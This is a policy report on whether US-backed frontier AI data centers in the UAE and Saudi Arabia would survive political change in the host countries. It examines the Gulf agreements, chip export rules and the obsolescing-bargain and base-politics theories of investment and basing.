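# Political durability of frontier AI data centers sited in other countries

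## What is being built abroad, and what could go wrong

A frontier AI data center has enough advanced chips to train the most capable AI models or serve them to users at scale. Most are in the United States, where the largest AI companies have their headquarters. Since 2025, American companies have also planned very large ones abroad, most visibly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the subjects of two agreements that President Trump announced in May of that year. These sites have a working life of a decade or more, and in that time the host country may get new leaders, a new political system, or a public that no longer wants the site. Political durability is the likelihood that a deal's main terms survive such changes.

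### What a site holds, and what it does

A frontier AI data center contains thousands of specialized processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, and fast networking that lets them work as one machine. The processing capacity they provide is known as compute. The site also has transformers, cooling equipment and backup generators. In December 2025 a site in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The largest planned sites will need gigawatts of power, and one gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

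Estimates put chips and other IT equipment at 70 to 80 percent of a site's capital cost, and owners replace them every three to six years. Some of this equipment is also easy to carry off. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that thieves could smuggle a standalone Nvidia H100 but would find some larger processors much harder to steal.

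A site also holds valuable files, above all the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other chips.

Training sets those numbers. It needs a great many of the newest chips, closely connected, and a host country also needs capital, energy, technical experts and the connectivity to move very large datasets, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Training does not need to be near users. Inference, which is running a finished model to answer queries, is more sensitive to distance because a long round trip slows the reply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think distance matters little for most uses today, but expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Many countries also have privacy laws that keep some work within their borders.

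An inference site must also hold a copy of the weights, so a company that trains at home and only serves users from abroad still has weights at risk there. Training and inference sites differ more in the effects of a shutdown. Closing a training site can halt work on a new model, while closing an inference site cuts off users, whom the company can move to other sites if it has spare capacity.

### Why companies look abroad

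The strongest reason to build abroad is the wait for electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, the site would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would reduce that by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million. They estimate that getting from project approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, excluding any delay from the Iran war of 2026. They call their conclusions tentative, and the two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is too small to put much weight on.

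The gap could widen, though. In 2024 new American power projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of thirty months for approval to connect to the grid, and another thirty-five to begin commercial operation. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. American utilities also depend on foreign equipment. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, reports that imports met 71 percent of U.S. demand for large power transformers in 2023, and that new White House restrictions on foreign grid components may lengthen the queue.

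Data centers in the United States also face local opposition. Polls in 2026 found that most Americans did not want a new data center in their own area. Some counties have stopped approving them, and legislators in several states want to do the same statewide. Gulf governments face less opposition of this kind, and their sovereign wealth funds have invested in AI infrastructure at a time when several AI developers rely on private capital.

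Cheap power is a weaker reason to build abroad, though people mention it most often. AGSI reports a Saudi research center's estimate that tariffs of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against about 9 cents for American industry, cut the lifetime cost of a data center by 30 percent. That is hard to believe for an AI site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an investment firm's estimate that annual depreciation of chips and servers costs about seven times as much as electricity. If so, even free power would cut the combined cost of the two by only an eighth. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and has one world price. Small frictions in regulation, finance or trust can wipe out that advantage. In Lokshin's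 model, the weak credibility of their institutions holds energy-rich developing countries back. If that is right, doubts about durability already affect where companies build, before any deal breaks.

The Gulf states want to host data centers to build an economy beyond oil and gain more influence with the great powers, according to the Middle East Institute (2026). A government with compute on its soil can tax it, inspect it and require local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would probably let a host do real harm, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. This leverage is part of the attraction for the current rulers, and their successors would inherit it.

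### Who takes part

A typical project has six parties:

- The host government supplies land, permits and often power, and makes the law that applies on the site.
- A host-state company, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi or Humain in Saudi Arabia, owns the buildings and sometimes the chips.
- The operator runs the site day to day. It may be an American cloud company or the host-state company itself.
- The chip maker sells the processors and supports them.
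- The AI developer trains or serves its models there, usually as a tenant. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes clear.
- The exporting government, here the United States, licenses the export of the chips.

One firm can fill several of these roles. AGSI compares the Gulf host to a landlord who owns the building, provides the power and writes the lease, while the tenant brings chips, models and customers.

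More than one government can therefore claim authority over the same machines. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, so the US government can give orders to an American operator in Abu Dhabi. When these claims conflict, the result depends on which state can enforce its claim, what the company does, and any agreement between the states. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which compares 47 countries and territories, similarly concludes that neither a firm's headquarters nor a site's location is enough to establish government control.

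The exporting government also has leverage through the chips, and it too changes its terms. On November 19, 2026, a U.S. rule took effect that requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

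### How compute is spread over the world

Most AI compute is still in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American share is lower in the big cloud companies' very large data centers, which do much besides AI, but TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports that it rose from 52 to 55 percent of capacity in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon*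 (2026) lists almost 1,500 large data centers in the pipeline worldwide, almost half of them in the United States. The Gulf has only a small part of existing capacity, and none of the twenty largest markets in Synergy's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) is there. Fifteen are in the United States, four in the Asia-Pacific region and one in Europe.

A data center's location does not determine who uses it or who runs it. Customers can reach many systems through the cloud, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who runs data centers by reviewing 775 projects outside the United States. The projects, some finished and some only planned, are in 123 countries and have a reported value of $360 billion. In mid-2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an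 AI search tool, one standard question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it returned nothing clear. They took their data from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports behind the answers and checked each entry themselves. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects |
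|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran under a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their projects were larger. Richardson and colleagues estimated that 54 percent of world capacity is in the United States and concluded that the U.S. government could claim legal authority over roughly 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This calculation assumes that every project without a known operator is outside U.S. authority. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is about 75 percent, which would raise the total to nearly nine-tenths. The 76 percent estimate could also be too high, since Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources.

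These are shares of legal claims, which matter only to the extent that a government can enforce them. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements. About 12 percent of the projects had met setbacks, most often because of political or regulatory trouble in the host country or shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. That figure combines delays, cancellations and a lack of customers, so it doesn't measure how often projects fail for political reasons.

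### What could go wrong

Brookings groups the security risks of a site abroad into four categories. Spies, insiders or armed groups could steal chips and weights or sabotage the equipment. The site is subject to the host's law, and the host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Growing dependence on the site could give the host leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving the capacity elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The site could also be physically attacked, and no agreement with the host can guarantee that it won't be. Political change in the host affects the first three risks, since it can give different people control of the same staff, laws and leverage, though Brookings does not list it as a separate risk.

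Political change in a host country takes two forms. A change of government brings new leaders under the same political system, by election or, in a monarchy, by succession within the ruling family. The ministries and state companies that signed the deal usually remain. A regime change replaces the system itself, through revolution, coup or transition to democracy, and the new rulers may see the deal as a private bargain made by the old ones. A foreign attack is neither. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country's government changed. Such losses are evidence about geography and air defense, but offer little evidence about whether a host will honor its deals.

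A deal under strain can end in several ways:

| Outcome | What happens | State of the site afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | One side uses pressure to change price, ownership or shares of the compute after the investment is made | Runs as before on new terms |
| Restriction | A government limits the site's customers, uses, power or supply of new chips | Runs below its capacity or for fewer users |
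| Closure | The host ends the deal, or the operator leaves | Stands idle, with the chips removed, stored or destroyed |
| Seizure | The host takes the property, openly or through rules that strip it of value (expropriation) | May run under a new operator while parts and support last |
| Loss of safety controls | Foreign companies and governments can no longer decide who uses, copies, watches or shuts down the chips and models | Runs, perhaps under the same contract and the same name |

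Different parties would rank these outcomes differently. An investor would fear seizure most. An exporting government worried mainly about the model weights might prefer a closure, with the chips shipped home, to a site whose operator keeps paying its bills after outside auditors have lost access. That last case is also the hardest to detect, because nothing visible has to change.

### Why bases and foreign investments are the usual comparisons

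The Gulf agreements are too new to have a track record, so analysts compare them with older arrangements. *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), a War on the Rocks commentary by the U.S. Army veteran Kody McKinley, has a section headed "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases". McKinley argues that American-backed data centers now quietly do some of what bases once did, by tying a partner to one side's technology. Both are also strategic assets of one state on another's land, there by consent, useful to the host's rulers and possible targets for those rulers' enemies at home and abroad. But soldiers can guard a base and fly out its most valuable equipment, whereas a data center has a civilian staff and may belong in part to the host. The host may also want a large share of the compute for itself, while a base mostly serves the state that sent the troops.

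Foreign investments in mines, oil fields and power plants are a better comparison for the commercial side, because the investor spends the money first and then depends on a government that can rewrite the rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point about compute: a government finds it easier to negotiate with a company that has already sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The comparison is weakest on the value of what a government could seize. Oil in the ground is still valuable decades after a government seizes the field, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and the host would need the same foreign suppliers for the next generation. A government that copied the model weights could hand back the whole site and still have the model.

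## What the Gulf agreements say

A deal's chance of surviving a change of rulers depends partly on its legal form. A treaty binds the state, whoever governs it. A commercial contract binds companies, and usually names a court or arbitrator that can award damages. An export license can be withdrawn by the government that granted it. An announcement binds nobody, though a government that ignores its own may lose some trust. The Gulf deals consist of announcements, licenses and private contracts. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a published AI treaty with the United States.

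### The framework with the UAE

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a very large AI campus. Their governments also announced an accompanying framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The framework's text does not seem to be public, so readers have to piece together its terms from the two governments' announcements, which don't match.

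The UAE's most concrete promise appears only in American accounts. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, which means passing American technology to people or countries not allowed to have it. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes the same framework in four short paragraphs. It mentions "joint commitments" and an Emirati investment program in the United States, but not the commitment to match data centers. In July 2026, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Commerce Department's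 export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reported that the UAE had reaffirmed the matching commitment.

Neither announcement contains a promise to cut AI ties with China. The closest is the clause on diversion, which covers American technology but not Emirati purchases from Chinese companies. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has gone further in his remarks, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him as saying, "We are not hedging." But Emirati officials told their American counterparts in March 2026 that they wanted closer alignment with U.S. technology while preserving the UAE's sovereign decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). A later Emirati government could buy Chinese systems without breaking any published promise.

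That March meeting was the first of a joint working group meant to implement and monitor the framework. The two governments had promised to establish the group within 30 days. They may have formally done so, but the group took ten months to meet.

The number of chips is uncertain too. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described a plan, still under negotiation, for 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth for the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the rest for American companies building in the UAE. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* shows that Reuters got the same annual figure from unnamed sources. Within a week, the Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs members of Congress, described the 500,000 chips as something the two countries had announced. The White House fact sheet doesn't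 include that number, so if the United States delivers far fewer chips, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it has broken the deal.

The framework's legal status is also unclear. BIS writes that the two governments signed it in May 2025. A photograph in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* shows Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investment company Mubadala, signing an agreement to build the campus. That agreement may be the framework, signed on behalf of the two states, or a separate document about the campus. Three weeks later, sources told Reuters that the campus deal was far from final. Congress may know more than the public, because U.S. law has required the State Department since 2023 to send it certain nonbinding instruments and binding executive agreements.

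The UAE Embassy cites the 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with the United States as part of the country's record of trust. That agreement is binding, has a published text, and went before Congress. U.S. law requires every agreement of that type to let the United States demand its nuclear material and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear weapon or abandons international safeguards. No public document on the AI campus contains a similar right to recover chips.

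### The campus and Stargate UAE

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 will build the site, and several American companies will be partners in running it. The compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", where hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The release does not identify who approves the other providers. The two governments also promised to cooperate on know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to check who its users are.

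Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first part of the campus. Under the plan in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds it and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set a target of 200 megawatts in 2026 and announced that the UAE would invest in OpenAI's American Stargate sites. The embassy's more recent page lists 500 megawatts of the campus as coming online in 2026, though the Iran war has since led to a redesign.

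The partners have kept their contracts private. Cisco joined through a memorandum of understanding, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Companies often use these to record an intention before they negotiate a binding contract. The public releases leave open who owns the chips, how long OpenAI's and Oracle's rights last, and whether either company may remove equipment if it leaves. Ownership matters because a hostile government would have to expropriate the chips if Oracle owns them. If G42 owns them, they are already in Emirati hands, and the foreign companies would mainly lose access.

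G42 is also hard to separate from the state. Mubadala and Microsoft both own stakes in it, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. While the present leaders stay in power, this probably makes the American companies' contracts with G42 easier to carry out, since one person can settle problems for both the company and the government. But a struggle within the ruling family could change both the UAE's policy and the management of the company that built the site.

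### G42, China and Microsoft

G42's relations with Chinese companies were the main American objection to selling it chips. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan but heavily footnoted staff report, says G42 had close business ties with the equipment maker Huawei and the genetics company BGI, and built its own infrastructure with Huawei. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that U.S. spies believed China had improved its missiles with technology from the UAE. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, G42 denied a *New York Times* account of its China ties and told reporters that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners.

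In 2023 G42 and BIS reached an understanding that the company would shrink its presence in China or face punitive measures, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg for *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Neither side published it at the time. G42 then stripped out Huawei equipment, and its China fund went to another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate. The Senate Democrats see that transfer as a way of hiding the ties. Their reading may be unfair to G42, but a promise like this covers only one company, so the same Chinese assets can stay in Abu Dhabi under another firm.

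In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the UAE Embassy says sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite the agreement's name, the companies wrote it, consulting both governments and giving them assurances. When Reuters reported its details in May 2024, the governments had no direct agreement with each other on transferring the technology. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on Emirati courts.

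The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is the only Gulf deal with a publicly known way of settling disputes. Arbitration would be useful in a commercial dispute, because an arbitrator could award Microsoft money and let it pursue G42's assets in other countries. It would help little if a new Emirati government ordered G42 to hand over data or models, because the government is not a party to the agreement and an award could not recover copied files.

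As a further assurance, G42 is now piloting a system called the Common Operating Picture, which the embassy says gives American partners a real-time view of the U.S. chips in the UAE and who uses them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised it and called it "a voluntary framework". If it is only voluntary, G42 may stop at any time. A license may also require it, in which case stopping would put future chips at risk, but the licenses aren't public. The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to define the standards for judging its own compliance.

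### The chip licenses

The projects described above remain plans until the chips arrive, and the United States approved exports in stages. In October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE only for American companies, not G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Microsoft was among those approved, and Smith said it had to satisfy "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. On November 19, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42. That is about a third of the 100,000 a year it would have received under the reported plan. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at OpenAI's site in Abilene, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

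*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about them. U.S. law generally keeps the contents of individual export licenses confidential, so the public can't see the terms that would matter most in a crisis: whether inspectors may enter without notice, whether the operator must shut the chips down on American orders, and what happens to chips already installed if the buyer breaks the rules.

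The first chips for the UAE arrived by May 2026. Two months later BIS replaced much of the case-by-case licensing with a regulation published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It is the most precise public text in any of the Gulf deals.

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips since July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed, with no expiry date. Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
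| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed, with no expiry date |
| MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 launched | License needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Everyone else | License needed, or the company may ask to join the approved list |

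The rule does not cap the number of chips. It also gives the Emirati state a stronger position than the 2025 announcements did, which reserved the campus's compute for American cloud companies and approved providers. The UAE's ministries and armed forces can now import advanced chips directly. Other restrictions still apply, including bans on certain end uses and users.

G42's position is weaker because its permission lasts only 270 days. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their status. The Secretary of Commerce, consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. The rule doesn't explain what would make them U.S. companies. An accompanying note is stricter and ends the authorization automatically on that date unless BIS issues a further notice. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control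 Status* (2026) notes that G42 and Core42, unlike the government and the American companies, did not get access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers a wider range of sensitive goods.

G42 executives responded by exploring the sale of a majority stake to American companies, The Next Web wrote in September 2026, citing Bloomberg. A sale would have mixed effects on durability. The U.S. government would gain legal authority over G42 as an American company, in addition to its authority over the chips. But a future Emirati government could then expropriate a foreign owner, whereas G42 now belongs largely to the Emirati elite.

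If the United States let the permission lapse, new exports and transfers within the UAE would again require a license, including those of related software and technology. G42 could keep and run the chips it had already installed, but its supply of upgrades would worsen. The United States can therefore do much more to stop a site from growing than to stop it from operating, at least through export rules alone.

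### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Less is public about Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman established Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in May 2025 as a state-owned company with backing from the sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (Soliman, 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*). President Trump visited Riyadh the same month and announced $600 billion of Saudi investment in the United States. In November 2025 the two governments signed a Strategic AI Partnership. The White House described it as a memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. Governments generally use a memorandum when they do not intend to bind themselves.

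In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for Humain and G42, on the same general conditions. Since July 2026, the UAE has had a list of approved buyers in a published regulation. Saudi Arabia has no equivalent, so Humain still depends on individual licenses. That makes its supply easier to interrupt quietly, because BIS can refuse or revoke a license by writing to the applicant, but would have to amend the regulation to remove Microsoft from the UAE list.

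Humain, like G42, ties the deal closely to one leader. In an ordinary succession, the next ruler would inherit full control of the company. The public documents contain no Saudi promise about what a successor could do with the chips.

### What the texts settle, and what they leave open

| Deal | Public text | Legal form | Who can end or change it | Disputes, inspection, chip ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
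| U.S.-UAE framework | Announcements only | Unclear | Unclear; either government could stop cooperating | A working group monitors progress; nothing public on disputes or ownership |
| Stargate UAE | Press releases | Private commercial contracts | The partners, on private terms | Governments promised customer checks; nothing public on ownership |
| Microsoft-G42 | Summaries | Contract between companies, with assurances to governments | The companies, on private terms | Arbitration in London; inspection terms private |
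| UAE chip rule | Full text | U.S. regulation | The U.S. government alone | Names permitted recipients; no duty to return chips |
| Humain chip approval | Short statement | U.S. export license | The U.S. government alone | Security and reporting conditions, text private |

Inspection depends on the host more than the American documents suggest. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. This is useful while both governments want it, but a host that wanted to hide a diversion could refuse to cooperate, and no public document requires it to let the officer into a data center.

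The private contracts may well cover termination, removal of equipment and political risk, as large cloud and leasing contracts often do. It would be surprising if Oracle's did not. But outsiders can't read them, which makes it hard to estimate what would happen if a deal broke down.

### Washington's own changes of terms

The exporting government has changed the rules more often than either host. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into those with free access to advanced chips, those with capped access, and those with none. The UAE was in the capped group. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Akin (2025), and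 on May 15 the president was in Abu Dhabi announcing the campus. A Gulf government that had planned around the January rule would have had to abandon that plan within four months, though in this case the change was welcome.

Despite the withdrawal, BIS's regulations still contain a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, as the agency acknowledged in its July 2026 rule. Under guidance from May 2025 and May 2026, it has chosen to enforce the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A new administration could start enforcing it elsewhere without writing a new rule. The UAE's exemptions are more secure because they are written into the regulations, but BIS could remove them quickly too. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for public comment and delayed effect, and the UAE rule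 took effect four days before its formal publication.

The easing may not last, because BIS's stated reasons for it include the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A reward for help in one war is a weak basis for such a long-lived site, since a later president may have different military priorities or allies. The November 19, 2026, rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies shows that new conditions can arrive after chips have been delivered.

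Many in Congress want the terms to stay adjustable. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to Lutnick that any agreement must preserve American "flexibility to revise terms as threats evolve". In August 2026 a letter from the Senate Banking Committee cited a Politico report that staff had warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead with the UAE rule.

The Senate Democrats' report goes further and ties the deal to the president's family. It cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Sheikh Tahnoon signed an agreement to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, four days before the January 2025 inauguration. The report argues that the purchase and later decisions in the UAE's favor "raise the possibility" of pay-to-play, but its case rests on timing and it offers no proof of an exchange. Even if the suspicion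 is wrong, it could make the deal less durable, because a Democratic president or Congress could come to see the chip permissions as a private bargain, much as new rulers in the Gulf might see the campus.

### A British comparison

Britain's arrangement with the United States is more open but, on paper, no stronger. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and published the whole text. It states that it creates no legally binding obligations. In the same week OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which is much smaller than the project in Abu Dhabi.

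The difference lies outside the memorandum. Britain is not in the groups of countries for which BIS enforces its license requirement, so companies can ship advanced chips there without applying for a license, unless the buyer has a Chinese parent or another restriction applies. Investors can also rely on ordinary British courts and planning law, which don't depend on an agreement with Washington. The UAE project needs continuing permission from the United States and the favor of a small group of rulers.

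Even so, the United States easily suspended work under the memorandum in December 2025, mainly because of trade disputes, including ones over British food standards and a tax on digital services.

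## Why a host government keeps or breaks a deal

The published texts contain little that would stop a Gulf government from ending or rewriting its AI deal. The deal's survival therefore depends heavily on whether the country's rulers still want it. Scholars have studied the same problem for decades in copper mines, oil fields and military bases. They disagree about whether the most important factor is the money the foreign party has already spent, the institutions behind the government's promise, or the decisions that the contract leaves open.

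### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign investor's bargain with its host tends to wear out, or obsolesce. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out the steps:

1. Before it invests, the company can choose among countries and has capital or skills that the host lacks, so the government offers generous terms.
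2. The company builds. A mine can't leave, and the government can now hold it hostage.
3. Over the years the government comes to value the company less, especially if the project earns more than either side expected and the profits go abroad.
4. Local firms learn the business and could take it over.
5. The government asks for more, from higher taxes up to the whole property.

A host government can reopen a deal without a change of government. The minister who signed it has the same reason to reopen it as a successor would, though a successor may find it less embarrassing.

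Vernon's account fits the nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s well but manufacturing badly. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study suggested that manufacturers, particularly in high technology, mostly kept the terms they had negotiated. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they first wanted to enter its market, and lost some of that power as they became part of the local economy. Even in mining, the investor's conduct mattered. Before Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country, and it obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

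Eden and colleagues list several ways for an investor to keep its bargaining power with a host government. It can keep bringing in new technology, take local partners, spread its sites over several countries, or give the government a stake. The Gulf projects do most of these. Nvidia releases new chips every year or two, and G42 and Humain are local partners with close ties to their rulers. On this evidence, a frontier AI data center's bargaining position is closer to a car factory's than to a copper mine's.

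The comparison with mines also fails because the host has money at risk too. In Vernon's account, the investor pays for the project, and the host waits until the money is spent to demand better terms. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building the campus, and its buildings and substations would be worth much less without American chips. The US government can therefore raise its demands once they are built, and may have already started by putting an expiry date on G42's permission to import chips.

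Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* identifies how leverage shifts over time as a key question about these deals. If Washington thought a Gulf state had broken its terms, it could cut export licenses. A Gulf government that felt cheated, or that decided AI had become too important to leave to others, could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to take control of the chips.

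### Contractual credibility

Vernon treats the host as a single bargainer. The political scientist Alexander Cooley asks what keeps a promise in force after the people who made it have gone. "Base Politics," his 2005 article in *Foreign Affairs*, compares countries that have hosted American bases and argues that their political systems explain much of the difference in how long the agreements last.

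In a mature democracy, democratic institutions have approved a basing agreement and an established legal order protects it, so a new government inherits it as an obligation. Cooley's best example is Spain, where José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won the 2004 election and soon pulled Spanish troops out of Iraq, but still let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón to support the war. Germany and Greece also opposed the invasion but allowed related operations on their soil.

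Cooley thinks dictators are less reliable hosts than democratic governments, though people often expect the opposite because dictators worry less about public opinion. If no constitution, independent court or elected legislature can bind a ruler, the ruler is free to break an agreement. The agreement also ends when the regime falls. The United States lost an air base in Libya after Muammar al-Qaddafi took power in 1969, and its listening posts in northern Iran after the Shah fell a decade later.

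A basing agreement is in most danger when a dictatorship gives way to a democracy. Because the deal brought the old ruler money and respectability, the opposition sees it as part of the old regime, and parties can win votes by attacking it. Cooley cites elections in Thailand, Greece and South Korea in which opposition leaders campaigned against the American presence and won office. The Philippine Senate refused to extend the lease on the Subic Bay naval station in 1991, five years after Ferdinand Marcos lost power. If Cooley is right, a basing agreement can look secure for decades under a dictator, then be very fragile for some years, then become stable again.

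Turkey looks like a counterexample to the theory that mature democracies keep basing agreements. Its parliament voted in 2003 against letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. Cooley blames the ruling party's inexperience and its quarrel with the army, both signs of a young democracy. That may be right, but the theory becomes impossible to refute if every democracy that refuses is called immature. A better test is to define maturity in advance and then count basing agreements.

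Japan and Italy, both mature democracies, kept their basing agreements with the United States after serious incidents involving American forces. Aldrich (2009), in a review of Cooley's later book, also called *Base Politics*, recalls that three American servicemen abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl on Okinawa in 1995, and that more than 85,000 people then protested against the bases. In 1998 a Marine Corps plane cut a ski-lift cable in Italy and killed 20 people. That both agreements lasted fits Cooley's account, but Japan and Italy also relied on the United States for their defense, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of their institutions from the effect of that reliance.

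Calder's *Embattled Garrisons* (2007) puts more weight on money and finds military bases hard to sustain without large payments to the host. If so, the usual American remedy for a dissatisfied host would be more aid. But money mostly flows from the Gulf to the United States, so Washington has little aid to withdraw there, though it can withhold chips.

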